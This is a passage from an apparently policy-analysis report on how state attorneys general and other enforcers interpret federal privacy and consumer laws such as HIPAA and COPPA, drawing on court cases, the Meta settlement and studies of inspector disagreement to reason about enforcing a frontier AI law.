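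Some of the terms Anthem agreed to are harder to derive from the rule's text. The company had to build its security program on "zero trust" principles, under which users and devices aren't trusted merely because they are inside the network. It also had to report regularly to its board of directors (Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Anthem to Pay $39.5 Million in Multistate Settlement over 2014 Data Breach*). But a company can agree to more than the law requires to end a case, so the complaint against Medical Informatics Engineering is better evidence of what the states thought the law demanded. It kept much closer to the rule's wording than the settlement did.

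States' reading of the duty seems to have shifted somewhat over time. In 2010, Connecticut announced that Health Net would improve its systems controls. By 2020, Anthem had to adopt a particular network design. HHS made no major change to the rule's security requirements between those years, but the rule requires organizations to review and update their measures as needed. If the duty had still meant in 2020 what it meant in 2003, it would have given poor protection against current hackers.

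In January 2025, HHS proposed adding some of these measures to the rule, including multi-factor authentication and a firmer encryption requirement. If it does, companies nationwide will have to adopt in advance measures that states have so far imposed after breaches. But the proposal also has vague language, such as a requirement that encryption meet "prevailing cryptographic standards," which it doesn't name. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health record software, raises this concern in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026). The group says HHS has delayed the final rule until at least July 2027.

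### Does anyone have to treat like cases alike?

HHS gave the encryption requirement its strictest reading in a case against the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. In 2012, a thief stole a faculty member's unencrypted laptop, which held data on 29,021 people, and a trainee lost an unencrypted USB drive. A visiting researcher lost another drive in 2013. HHS fined the center $4,348,000.

In 2021, a federal appeals court canceled the fine in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*. Judge Andrew Oldham wrote that the regulation requires "a mechanism" to encrypt data, and that the center had one. It gave employees encryption devices and training and had them sign an agreement to encrypt portable data, though three people had failed to do so. The HHS judge who upheld the fine had read the regulation as requiring that unauthorized users never gain access to any system containing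 patient data. The appeals court said the regulation did not require this, though HHS could write one that did.

The court also found that HHS had treated similar organizations differently. An employee of Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, had lost an unencrypted laptop in a burglary. The laptop held data on more than 33,000 patients, but HHS imposed no penalty. HHS replied that it judges each case on its facts. The court agreed that it must, but held that it still had to explain the difference. Otherwise, Oldham wrote, an agency could "give free passes to its friends and hammer its enemies". HHS had also applied a yearly cap of $1.5 million to violations for which Congress had set a cap of $100,000.

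The requirement to "treat like cases alike" comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which binds federal agencies but not state attorneys general. Minnesota never had to explain why a lost laptop contributed to a $2.5 million settlement and a ban from the state when Cedars-Sinai had paid HHS nothing. Even if every state adopted a similar rule, each attorney general's office would only have to be consistent with its own past cases, and Connecticut could keep asking for ten times as much as Indiana.

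Judges give defendants some protection. HHS can impose a penalty itself, subject to later review, but a state has to ask a federal court for HIPAA damages. The court can reduce them after weighing the same factors that HHS may consider. A company could cite more lenient outcomes elsewhere, but the judge would not have to follow them. This protection matters little when companies settle, as Health Net, Accretive, Premera and Anthem all did.

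The court's reading of "a mechanism" could limit states too, at least within the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A hospital there that provides encryption tools could rely on that reading if a state sued over one unencrypted laptop. The state might still argue that the hospital had failed to reduce its risks to a reasonable level, a separate and vaguer requirement that the court did not interpret.

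### Tracking tools on hospital websites

A second comparison is a dispute over website tracking, which concerns HIPAA's privacy regulations rather than its Security Rule. The privacy regulations restrict who a hospital may share patient information with. Many hospitals had put code from companies such as Meta and Google on their websites to measure advertising and traffic. The code could send those companies a visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, along with the page the visitor was reading.

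In December 2022, HHS issued guidance that treated this combination as protected health information in many cases, even on public pages that needed no login. It revised the guidance in March 2024 so that protection depended on why the person was visiting. A visit to a hospital's page on cancer treatment would be protected if a patient was looking for a second opinion but not if a student was researching a term paper, and the hospital would usually have no way to tell the two apart.

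In December 2023, while the original guidance was in force, NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital paid New York State $300,000 over disclosures made through tracking tools on its website. The attorney general's office treated the disclosures as HIPAA violations, a position broadly in line with the federal one at the time.

In June 2024, in a case brought by the American Hospital Association, a federal district judge in Texas struck down the part of the guidance that covered public web pages. The judge held that an IP address and a visit to a public page do not show whose health is at issue or why the person is looking. HHS appealed but then dropped the appeal. The rest of the guidance stayed in place, including the part on pages where patients log in.

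The ruling did not bind state attorneys general, who were not parties to the case, or judges in other states. Oregon's attorney general could still argue in a federal court there that tracking on public pages violates HIPAA, but could no longer cite HHS's guidance. If the hospital had promised its visitors privacy, suing under the state's consumer protection law would be safer. A hospital system with websites in Texas and New York would then have good reason to remove the tracking code from both.

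## How have states read the children's privacy law COPPA?

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) limits what information websites and apps can collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Congress kept the statute short and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write the details. The FTC's rule took effect in 2000, and states have been able to enforce it since.

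States have mostly followed the FTC's reading of COPPA. Their clearest departure from it, in a New Mexico case about schools, failed in court. The hard disputes have been about whether COPPA covers a company at all, with much less argument about what a covered company must do.

### A short statute and a long rule

COPPA applies to websites and apps "directed to children", and to any others whose operator has "actual knowledge" of collecting personal information from a child. The FTC's rule specifies what the operator's notice to parents must contain and lists acceptable ways to get their consent, such as a signed form or a call to trained staff. Parents can also see what an operator holds about their child, have it deleted, and refuse further collection.

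The states' power to sue under COPPA depends on the FTC's rule. The official text on the federal government's govinfo site lets a state sue in federal court over a practice that "violates any regulation of the Commission". An attorney general can't use COPPA to make companies renew parents' consent every year, because the FTC's rule doesn't require it. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, by contrast, states can usually sue directly under the statute's ban on "abusive" practices.

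A state can't sue a company while the FTC has a case pending against it over the same rule, as PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §6504* explains. COPPA doesn't list civil penalties among states' remedies, so states often add claims under their own consumer protection laws.

The FTC can end some disputes by amending its COPPA rule. The statute's list of personal information includes any identifier that the FTC decides would let someone contact a specific person. In 2013, the FTC used this power to add persistent identifiers, such as a number stored in a cookie that lets a website recognize the same browser on each visit. Before then, these identifiers counted as personal information only if a company linked them to something like a name.

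The rule is detailed but left three questions open. To decide whether a service is directed to children, an enforcer looks at its subject matter, visual content, music, animated characters, advertising and audience, but the rule does not specify how to weigh these factors. Neither the statute nor the rule defines "actual knowledge". The rule also requires "any reasonable effort" to notify parents and get their consent, but does not specify whether a school can consent on their behalf.

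### From Texas to YouTube

Texas brought the first state suits under COPPA in December 2007. Attorney General Greg Abbott accused the operators of The Doll Palace, a site with dress-up dolls, and GamesRadar, a video game site, of collecting children's personal information without the required notice and consent. The FTC had brought similar cases for years, so the Texas suits did not introduce a new reading of the law.

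In 2012, New Jersey sued 24x7digital, the maker of the TeachMe learning apps, for sending children's names and device numbers to an outside analytics company. The suit came before the 2013 amendment, but the state alleged that the company sent the numbers together with the names, which the old rule already covered. In 2013, New Jersey settled with Dokogeo, whose scavenger-hunt app used cartoon characters and players' locations. The state used factors from the FTC's list to argue that the app was directed to children.

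In 2016, New York settled with Viacom, Mattel, JumpStart and Hasbro over tracking by outside companies on children's sites such as Nick Jr. and Neopets. Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart paid a total of $835,000. New York was applying the FTC's 2013 decision on persistent identifiers, but it also made the companies scan their sites regularly for unexpected trackers, which the COPPA rule did not specifically require. As in the HIPAA settlements, the companies agreed to do more than the state read the law to require.

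New York also followed the FTC closely on actual knowledge. In 2018, it reached a $4.95 million settlement with AOL, which had auctioned advertising space on children's sites. Some owners had told AOL that COPPA covered their sites, and AOL's own reviewers had identified others. FTC commentary from 2013 had given both situations as typical examples of actual knowledge.

States' reading of COPPA expanded most in a 2019 case in which New York and the FTC accused YouTube of tracking viewers of channels that showed toys and nursery rhymes. YouTube described itself as a general-audience service, but the FTC and New York treated individual channels as directed to children. They argued that YouTube knew about the channels because it had promoted itself to toy companies as a way to reach young viewers. Google, YouTube's owner, paid $170 million, including $34 million to New York.

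Because they filed a single complaint, we can't tell from the case what either would have argued alone. The visible disagreement was within the FTC, where two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, who later ran the CFPB, thought the terms were too lenient. He disagreed more about how severely to enforce the law than about what it meant.

### Who has "actual knowledge"? New Mexico and the advertising companies

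New Mexico's attorney general, Hector Balderas, used COPPA more aggressively. In 2018, he sued Tiny Lab, a Lithuanian maker of games such as Fun Kid Racing, and several advertising companies, including Twitter and Google. Tiny Lab had built the advertising companies' code into its games. According to the state, the code collected data about children and used it to target advertising at them.

Under the FTC's rule, the developer of a child-directed app is liable for improper data collection even if it did not know about the collection. An advertising company is liable only if it has actual knowledge that the app is directed to children.

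New Mexico argued that the advertising companies had actual knowledge that the games were for children, because each game sent its title and its developer's name to their servers, which sent back advertisements suited to children. Judge Martha Vázquez rejected the argument in April 2020. She reasoned that an automatic exchange of data doesn't make anyone at a company aware of what a game is like. A title such as Fun Kid Racing might at most show that the companies should have known, which isn't enough under the rule. If routine signals were enough, the requirement of actual knowledge would limit nothing, because every advertising company with code in a children's game would be liable.

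The FTC's 2013 commentary supported her. In it, the FTC said that a company would usually have actual knowledge that an app was for children if the developer told the company directly or one of the company's representatives recognized it. But the FTC had also said that other facts might amount to actual knowledge, so New Mexico was stretching the FTC's reading rather than contradicting it.

The claim against Google survived because Google's staff had looked at the games. Google had accepted most of them into Designed for Families, a section of its app store whose apps it reviewed for relevance to children. In 2018, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, warned Google that 84 Tiny Lab apps might be wrongly listed as for a mixed audience. Google investigated and replied that the apps were for families in general.

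Google asked the judge to reconsider, citing an exception for services that don't target children as their primary audience. Such a service isn't treated as directed to children if it asks users' ages before collecting data and protects those who say they are under 13. Vazquez (2021), in *Balderas v. Tiny Lab Productions et al*, agreed that she had wrongly treated this exception as irrelevant. If it were irrelevant, Google could be liable for an app whose developer had complied with the law.

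She still refused to dismiss the claim. The state had described games for children aged two to ten, with controls that "even a toddler" could use, so their primary audience was plausibly children. Google had reviewed the games twice and could have learned this each time. Its reply to the researchers might not have reflected what it knew.

One judge had read the same detailed rule in two ways within ten months, though the claim against Google survived under both readings. IAPP's *Google, New Mexico reach settlement over children's privacy claims* (2021) reported that Google settled that August on undisclosed terms. That December, the FTC brought a similar case against the advertising exchange OpenX, and that case also relied on the company's human review of apps.

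COPPA preempts state-law liability that is inconsistent with it. Vazquez explained that once New Mexico's COPPA claims against Twitter and the other companies failed, its state-law claims against them failed too. Under HIPAA, states can still pursue state-law claims if their federal claims fail.

Under this reading, Google faced trial because it had checked the games, while companies that had relied on automatic signals did not. A company that wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason not to check.

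### Who can consent for a student? New Mexico and Google's school products

In February 2020, Balderas sued Google again, this time over G Suite for Education, a package of email, document and classroom tools. He alleged that Google collected students' data for its own commercial purposes without notifying their parents or getting their consent. Google answered that schools had handled both the notice and the consent, as FTC guidance allowed.

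In its *Order on Google's Motion to Dismiss and Motion for Judicial Notice* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico distinguishes two roles for a school. A school acting as the parents' agent consents on their behalf, which FTC guidance allows if the company fully explains its data practices to the school and uses the data only for the school's benefit. A school acting as an intermediary passes information to parents and collects their consent, which can also cover commercial uses.

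Under Google's contract, schools consented on parents' behalf to core services such as Gmail and Docs. Extra services such as YouTube were off by default, and a school had to get parents' consent before turning them on for students under 18.

New Mexico wanted Google to deal with parents directly. It argued that the court didn't have to defer to the FTC's guidance and that, even if it did, the guidance didn't cover data collected for commercial purposes.

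Judge Nancy Freudenthal accepted the state's preferred test for deference, under which a court follows an agency's view only as far as the view is persuasive. She was persuaded by the FTC's view that schools can act as parents' agents. The FTC had studied the question for years, and the law required only a reasonable effort to reach parents. Schools also know which adult has custody of a child, while an online company usually doesn't.

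The judge called the school's role as an intermediary a "closer call" because the FTC had mentioned it in 1999 without giving it the same detailed guidance. Google pointed out that the FTC lets companies use app stores to collect parents' consent, and argued that a school should be at least as acceptable. The judge agreed, and noted that New Mexico had not alleged that any school had failed to get consent where the contract required it.

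New Mexico also complained that Google's notice used terms no child under 13 would understand. This argument failed because the rule requires a notice that parents can understand.

New Mexico's suit against Google is the clearest state departure from the FTC's reading in COPPA's record. The court relied on FTC guidance to reject the state's position, without the FTC appearing in the case, even though guidance doesn't bind a court as a rule does. New Mexico appealed in November 2020, according to Hunton's *New Mexico AG Files Notice of Appeal in Suit Against Google*, then settled the following year before the appeals court ruled.

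The FTC later moved slightly toward New Mexico's concerns. In 2023, it accused Edmodo, an online classroom platform, of shifting its COPPA duties onto schools and teachers without giving them the information they needed. The FTC still accepted that schools could consent for parents, but it objected to how Edmodo had relied on schools and to its use of students' data for advertising.

### Roku, Meta and services for everyone

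Most children's internet use now happens on services that also have adult users, which makes it harder to judge whether COPPA covers them. In April 2025, Michigan sued Roku, which makes streaming devices and runs a platform for other companies' channels. The state alleged that Roku collected children's voice recordings, locations and viewing histories without parental consent. It pointed to content that Roku offered specifically for children and to the lack of separate profiles for them. Roku said it strongly disagreed. Michigan treated part of a general service as directed to children, which builds on the YouTube case and extends a reading that the FTC already shared.

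In the largest test, thirty-three states sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in 2023. They claimed that Meta had deceived the public about its platforms' harms to teenagers and had broken COPPA. The states said Meta kept "extensive internal records" of Instagram users under 13, according to MediaPost's *Meta 'Frequently' Collected Data From Known Children, States Allege*. Meta replied that it banned such users and didn't know which ones remained.

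In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a trial was needed to decide whether Facebook and Instagram were directed to children, because the answer depended on all the circumstances (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The states' evidence included a document estimating that Facebook had about five million monthly web visitors under 13 in the United States. Meta cited its age limit and its mostly adult audience.

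Actual knowledge was just as contested. The states pointed to several groups of accounts, and Meta had an answer for each.

| Accounts | States' argument | Meta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The user changed their birth date to one under 13 | The user had told Meta their age | In one internal analysis, 70% of such accounts seemed to involve fraud |
| A reviewer flagged the user as possibly under 13 | The reviewer recognized a child | Meta told reviewers to flag accounts when unsure |
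| The account was linked or matched to one already flagged | Meta chose not to act on the link | Relatives link accounts, and software matches are only probable |
| Meta deleted the account after flagging it | Meta had decided the user was a child | The user had only failed to appeal successfully |

The judge sent all four disputes to trial. She also held that "actual knowledge" includes willful blindness, meaning deliberate action to avoid learning a fact. A 2020 internal memo said Meta had made enforcement against underage users a lower priority because the legal risk of holding such knowledge "incentivizes not knowing". The Tiny Lab ruling created a similar incentive, which a doctrine of willful blindness would partly correct. The two rulings don't directly conflict, because New Mexico hadn't shown that Twitter or the others had deliberately avoided the truth.

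The states defended the FTC's reading of COPPA on data that a company collects before learning that a user is a child. Meta argued that COPPA covers only data it collects while knowing that a user is a child, so it could keep using data it had collected earlier. The FTC's rule covers operators that know they are "collecting or maintaining" a child's information, and Meta said the words "or maintaining" went beyond the statute. The court found Meta's reading untenable because the statute itself requires consent for "use" as well as collection, so it didn't decide whether the FTC had exceeded its power.

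If a court struck down part of the rule, the states' claims under that part would presumably fail too, because COPPA allows states to sue only over violations of the FTC's regulations.

The states also accused Meta of using underage users' data to train its AI models. Meta said it marked data from flagged accounts as off limits for business purposes, and the judge left that dispute for trial too.

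The judge decided one part of the COPPA claim for the states. She found that Meta had not notified parents, obtained their consent or let them review their children's data. A trial still had to decide whether Meta was required to follow COPPA at all, according to Daily Journal's *Judge finds Meta violated child privacy law but leaves key COPPA question*, though headlines described the ruling as finding a violation.

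### How the Meta settlement changed what states will enforce

The trial began on August 18, 2026, and never reached a verdict on that question. Meta settled eight days later with 47 states, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* (2026). The District of Columbia and three territories joined the settlement, while Texas made a separate deal. In the *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), the two sides asked the court to enter the consent judgment as a "complete resolution" of the states' complaint. Meta admitted no liability.

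We can learn little about COPPA from the size of the Meta settlement. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026) puts the amount at up to $17.1 billion, but the settlement also resolved the states' broader claims about harm to teenagers. Many of the safety features it requires protect users aged 13 to 17, whom COPPA doesn't cover. An IAPP opinion column described the result as a framework that lawmakers had long sought "but could not require".

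One clause does release Meta from some COPPA claims. Meta promised to develop a model that predicts which users are under 13, and training and testing the model requires children's data. The 51 attorneys general gave up COPPA claims over data that Meta keeps solely to improve how it detects and removes these users. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* explains that the release also covers future claims, but not the use of the data for advertising or marketing. Meta's promise to build the model depends on the FTC continuing to apply its policy statement on COPPA enforcement.

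In June, the states persuaded the court that Meta could not freely use a child's data once it discovered the child's age. In August, they agreed not to sue if Meta used such data for this one purpose. That may be sensible, since better detection protects children, but the agreement covers only Meta and leaves the states' reading of COPPA unchanged. Oregon could still sue Snap for keeping the same data for the same reason. The FTC didn't sign the release and could still sue Meta.

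### Did the 2025 rule adopt the states' readings?

In April 2025, a week before Michigan sued Roku, the FTC published its first major amendments to the COPPA rule since 2013. Attorneys general had recommended updates to the FTC in a letter that NAAG described in 2024. An attorney general who wants COPPA to require more can therefore ask the FTC to change the rule as well as argue for a new reading in court.

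| Question | What states had argued | What the FTC did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What shows that a service is directed to children? | New York and the FTC had used YouTube's pitches to toy companies | Listed marketing plans and statements to other companies as evidence |
| Do automatic signals give an advertising company actual knowledge? | New Mexico said yes | Kept the existing standard |
| Can schools consent for parents? | New Mexico said Google had to deal with parents directly | Dropped a proposal to write a school exception into the rule |
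| Does AI training need parental consent? | The states suing Meta said yes | Said in commentary that giving children's data to outside companies for AI training needs separate consent |

The new language on marketing evidence is the best example of a reading that states may have helped establish, though New York and the FTC had argued for it together. The overlap on AI training is probably a coincidence, because the states developed that claim against Meta mainly during 2025, and it concerned Meta's own use of data, while the FTC was discussing disclosure to others.

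The FTC neither adopted nor rejected New Mexico's position on schools. It said it was waiting for the Education Department to change its student privacy regulations. The older guidance remains, so another state could still argue that a court shouldn't follow it.

The FTC also clarified the exception at issue in Tiny Lab. Under the new wording, a mixed-audience service is still a kind of child-directed service, but it can treat visitors as adults or teenagers unless it identifies them as under 13. This settles some of the questions Judge Vázquez had to work out, though enforcers can still disagree about who an app's primary audience is.

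### Where detail helped and where it didn't

COPPA's rule seems to have left less room for different readings than a bare standard would have. In the Meta case, nobody needed to argue about what counted as adequate notice to parents, because the rule plainly required notice and Meta had sent none. Almost the whole dispute was about whether the rule covered Meta, which depended on phrases the rule had left open.

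How much a federal regulation leaves states to work out depends on how specific it is. COPPA's rule specifies the steps a company must take, so it left states much less to work out than HIPAA's Security Rule did.

States have brought few COPPA cases, and many of those settled, so the evidence is limited. States can also bring their bolder legal theories under other laws, which may make their readings of COPPA look more uniform than they otherwise would. In the Meta case, states used their own consumer protection laws to challenge the design of the platforms, while their COPPA claims stayed fairly close to the FTC's position.

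The FRONTIER Act has almost the opposite structure to COPPA. Numerical thresholds determine which developers it covers, and the phrases open to interpretation are in the duties themselves. To narrow the range of readings as the FTC's rule did, the Commerce Department would have to specify what developers must do. A regulation that merely repeated the statute's words would leave states as much room for interpretation as before.

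Keeping such a rule current would be difficult. The FTC began its latest review of the COPPA rule in 2019 and finished in 2025, then gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. If Commerce wrote a safety test into a rule, the test could be obsolete long before a review that slow was finished. States would then have to choose between enforcing an outdated test and arguing that the statute requires something newer.

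## What do studies that count or test enforcers' decisions show?

States have seldom contradicted one another in court over the Dodd-Frank Act, HIPAA or COPPA. But lawsuits are a poor sample of enforcers' views, because they leave out every company that an office decided not to sue. To get a fuller picture, some researchers have counted every case of a certain kind and found little sign of conflict. Others have compared officials who judged the same bank, nursing home or restaurant, and found that they often disagreed.

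### How often states use federal powers

Widman and Cox (2011), in *State Attorneys General's Use of Concurrent Public Enforcement Authority*, examined how attorneys general had used sixteen federal consumer protection laws that expressly let states sue. They sorted the cases by whether one state or several brought them and by whether a federal agency took part. They described the states' use of these powers as "measured" and found that state and federal enforcers cooperated closely.

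The study also concluded that fears that states would enforce too much or inconsistently "have not been realized in actual practice" (quoted in Cox, Widman and Totten, *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement*, 2018).

Totten had earlier read the 2011 study as suggesting that states were slow to use these powers. If so, the lack of inconsistency is less reassuring, because states had few chances to disagree. States used telemarketing laws by far the most, so there was probably little to compare for many of the other laws. The study also came before states began using the Dodd-Frank Act.

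### Every consumer protection case resolved in 2014

For the 2018 article, Cox and colleagues tried to collect every case that state and federal enforcers resolved in 2014 under broad bans on unfair or deceptive practices. State offices don't routinely publish these cases, so the researchers sent open-records requests to every attorney general and to five state consumer agencies. All of them replied. Of the 798 cases collected, states acting alone resolved 671, the FTC or the CFPB acting alone resolved 104, and several enforcers acting together resolved 23.

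The state cases are a useful guide to what many independent enforcers do with similar words, because the state bans resemble the federal one and are just as vague. But most of the cases relied on state law, so they were not concurrent enforcement of one federal text.

The researchers sorted the states and the District of Columbia into groups by how they used their power.

| Group | Number of enforcers | What they did in 2014 |
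|---|---|---|
| Non-enforcers | 9 | Made little or no use of the law |
| Low-volume | 9 | Resolved two to five cases |
| Low-volume plus | 4 | Resolved two to ten cases, one of them worth more than $1 million |
| Outsourcers | 5 | Brought a few cases against very large companies, mostly through outside lawyers |
| Street cops | 6 | Brought many cases against individuals and tiny businesses |
| Street cops plus | 5 | Did the same, but also pursued some larger companies |
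| Heavies | 9 | Brought many cases, more often against large companies, and led most joint actions |
| Outliers | 4 | Fitted none of these patterns |

Federal and state enforcers also chose different targets. Home repair and construction made up 15 percent of the products and services in state cases and none in FTC cases. Websites and data services made up 12 percent in FTC cases and less than 1 percent in state cases. In 2014 the states mostly left data privacy to the FTC, but they have since sued technology companies much more, as the Meta case shows.

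The penalties differed as well. The FTC settled for an injunction and no money in 58 percent of its cases, compared with 8 percent for states, excluding cases that a company lost by not responding. States were also about twice as likely as the FTC to ban a defendant from some kind of business.

These are all differences in enforcement intensity or choice of target. The researchers recorded what enforcers alleged and what they won. They did not try to measure whether Ohio and Oregon meant the same thing by "unfair", and the cases would have provided little evidence on that question because so few tested the limits of the law. In more than half of the single-state cases, the defendants were only individuals, or the largest company had annual revenue below $592,000 or no more than six employees.

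Courts or hearing officers decided only 32 of the 798 cases after a contest, and the enforcer won 31 of them. The exception was an Indiana suit over mailings from a company calling itself "Local Records Office". Defendants appealed five of the state victories. Two of those appeals were dismissed, so appeals courts had three chances to explain what the words meant. None of the joint cases, which involved the largest companies, reached a contested decision.

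A single year is a short period for judging any one state, since an office with two cases in 2014 might have had five in 2015. But the unevenness among states seems to last. Open Casebook, an online collection of law school materials, quotes a 2019 study that found more than 7,600 state attorney general cases since 2000. Massachusetts had announced 1,765 of them on its own and New York 1,128, together more than a third. Because the figures come from announcements, they may partly reflect which offices publicize their cases more.

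In *Protecting Consumer Protection* (2021), Widman repeated the 2014 study after federal enforcement had weakened under the first Trump administration. Many states had moved quickly to fill the gap, according to the abstract on Public Citizen's consumer law blog, but Widman found that their strategies did not line up closely with party. This is some evidence against the idea that states enforcing an AI law would split into two partisan camps, but it is indirect, because a Republican and a Democrat who bring the same number of cases could still disagree about what the law requires.

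### Would the federal agency have called it illegal?

In *Are State Consumer Protection Acts Really Little-FTC Acts?*, Butler and Wright (2010) tried to compare state and federal readings directly. They had experts apply the FTC's own standard to claims that consumers had brought under state laws modeled on the FTC's statute. The experts found that the FTC's standard would have allowed the conduct in many of these cases, including nearly half of those the consumer had won.

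So courts can, and often do, accept readings of familiar words that the federal agency would reject. But these were private plaintiffs whose lawyers hoped to be paid, and some states had deliberately written or interpreted their laws more broadly than the federal one. An attorney general suing under a federal statute would have to argue about that statute, and a judge would probably want to know what the federal agency thought. The study shows how far similar laws can diverge when different people enforce them and different courts interpret them, but it is much weaker evidence of how far readings of a single law can diverge.

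### One bank, two examiners

The best evidence on officials who apply identical rules comes from banking. A state-chartered bank is supervised by both the state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The two supervisors take turns examining the bank every 12 or 18 months, and both grade it on the same scale from 1 (soundest) to 5.

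In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared the grades that state and federal examiners gave the same banks. The examiners took turns on a schedule fixed in advance, so a bank couldn't put off the tougher examiner until its finances improved. If the study had compared state-supervised banks with federally supervised ones, any difference in grades might have come from the banks.

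One study found that federal examiners lowered a bank's grade almost twice as often as state examiners did, as Amit Seru, one of the researchers, reports in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*. The study covered examinations from 1996 through 2010 at banks with assets below $10 billion and grades of 3 or better, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Seru told the newspaper that including weaker banks did not change the results.

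Federal examiners could downgrade banks almost twice as often as state examiners and still agree with them about most banks. In a hypothetical group of 100 banks, if state examiners downgraded 5 and federal examiners downgraded the same 5 and 5 more, they would agree about 95. The disagreements would all be about banks near the cutoff for a downgrade, where the grade matters most to the bank.

Banks changed what they did, or at least what they reported, depending on who was examining them. In an earlier draft, Agarwal and colleagues (2012) found that banks reported more bad loans, more capital relative to their assets, and lower profits when a federal agency was in charge. Banks could adjust to one examiner at a time, but an AI developer would face all of its enforcers at once, so it could not relax when a milder one took over.

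Some states were also more lenient than others, and more banks failed in the lenient ones. That could be because the lenient states happened to have weaker economies. But in the 2013 version, Agarwal and colleagues found that the more lenient a state was toward a particular bank, compared with the federal examiners, the more likely that bank was to get into severe trouble later. The federal examiners seem to have been noticing real problems rather than just being harsh.

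The researchers' explanation for the gap changed between drafts. In 2012 they attributed some of the variation to the industry's influence over its regulators and some to the characteristics of supervisory staff. By 2013 they had found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the suspicion that state examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. They pointed instead to money, staff and how much each regulator cared about the local economy. An examiner who marks down the only lender in a farming town may leave farmers without credit that spring, and a state official is likely to care more about this than a federal one. On this account, state and federal examiners could be honest and read the rules the same way in the abstract, yet decide close cases differently because they weigh the consequences differently.

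### Nursing homes that two teams inspect

A similar comparison exists for nursing homes. State inspectors check whether homes meet federal standards, and federal inspectors visit a sample of those homes soon afterwards and make their own findings.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed these second visits in 2008. In fiscal years 2002 to 2007, about 15 percent of the visits turned up at least one violation of the most serious kinds, in which residents had been harmed or were in immediate danger, that the state team had failed to cite. About 70 percent turned up a less serious violation that the state had missed. In nine states, a quarter or more of the second visits turned up a missed serious violation, while in seven states none did.

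The lower rate for serious violations might mean that inspectors agree more when the stakes are higher, but serious violations are also rarer, so there are fewer to miss. The comparison assumes the federal team is correct, and it can't distinguish inspectors who saw a problem and thought it acceptable from those who never saw it. The results are also nearly two decades old. They still show that states did not produce the same findings despite a detailed federal standard, federal funding and regular federal checks.

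### Restaurant inspectors in pairs

Differences between state and federal officials might come from politics, budgets or rivalry. An experiment in King County, Washington, removed all three factors because every inspector worked for the same county health department.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food program, began the trial in 2014. They randomly assigned half of the food safety staff to peer review. For sixteen weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading inspections, but each scored the restaurant separately. The county then used the results to identify which violations confused inspectors most and trained inspectors on those violations.

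Ho and Elias (2016) report in *Government Under Review* that two inspectors who looked at identical conditions disagreed nearly 60 percent of the time.

A figure this high depends on what counts as disagreement. If two inspectors check fifty requirements and agree on each one 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, they will still differ on at least one requirement in 64 percent of restaurants. A frontier AI framework would also have many parts, so two careful readers could easily agree about most of them and still disagree about whether the developer had complied.

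The county's inspectors had ample instructions, since the federal model food code runs to nearly 800 pages. They still disagreed about how large a risk was and how the code applied to what they saw, according to an account on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog. One inspector, who had assumed they knew the code, called the comparison with colleagues a "wake-up call."

This complicates the lesson from COPPA, where a detailed rule seemed to leave states less to argue about. That rule mostly lists steps that are easy to check, such as sending parents a notice, while much of a food code covers physical conditions that vary from kitchen to kitchen. Extra detail helps when it replaces a judgment with something anyone can verify, but otherwise it may add more judgments.

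*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) compared more than 28,000 inspections by the two halves of the staff and found that peer review raised the number of violations that inspectors detected and scored by 17 to 19 percent. Peer review also appeared to make inspectors more consistent. Ho and Elias told Stanford Lawyer that the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so both effects came from lenient inspectors becoming more like strict ones. King County made peer review standard practice.

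Random assignment makes this good evidence that peer review caused the change, at least in one county. It is weaker evidence that the new level of citations was right, because Ho measured how many violations inspectors cited, and more citations are an improvement only if the additional ones matter. For example, an inspector who sees a colleague cite a cracked tile may start citing cracked tiles whether or not they make anyone ill.

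### Why disagreements rarely show up in court

Two states seldom look at the same thing. That is much of the reason conflicts between states are so hard to find in court records, even though officials who do look at the same thing disagree this much.

If two attorneys general each investigate 20 randomly chosen companies a year in an industry of 1,000, they will both investigate the same company an average of only 0.4 times a year. Even if they disagreed as often as the King County inspectors, they would disagree only once every four years.

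Most of those disagreements would also be missing from the public record. Researchers can compare restaurant inspectors' decisions because inspectors file a report even when they find nothing wrong, but an attorney general who finds nothing wrong usually just closes the file. If New York sues a lender and Ohio decides that the same lender did nothing illegal, the public record contains only New York's lawsuit.

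Most cases that reach the record are easy ones. A contractor who takes a deposit and never returns to fix the roof has broken the law under any reading of it, and "failure to deliver" was a common claim in the state cases of 2014. The enforcers won 31 of 32 contested decisions, which is consistent with easy cases, although tiny defendants with little money for lawyers would also help explain the wins.

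States often act together in large cases, where the meaning of the law is more likely to be in doubt, and this can make them look more united than they are. Cox and colleagues note that a state may contribute only its signature to a joint action, and that a state that refuses to sign can lose millions of dollars. A settlement signed by forty attorneys general is therefore good evidence that their offices preferred the money to litigating on their own, but weak evidence that each office studied the law and reached the same view.

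Part of the gap also arises because the two kinds of study measure different things. Courts mostly see disputes about what a phrase means. Inspectors can agree about the phrase and still differ on whether a restaurant passes, because only one of them checked behind the refrigerator. Lawyers wouldn't call that difference a conflict over the law.

The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. States have not often taken openly opposed positions on federal law, but officials who apply the same text to the same facts often reach different results. The court records can't show that attorneys general would agree if they all had to judge the same company, because that has almost never happened.

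### What carries over to attorneys general

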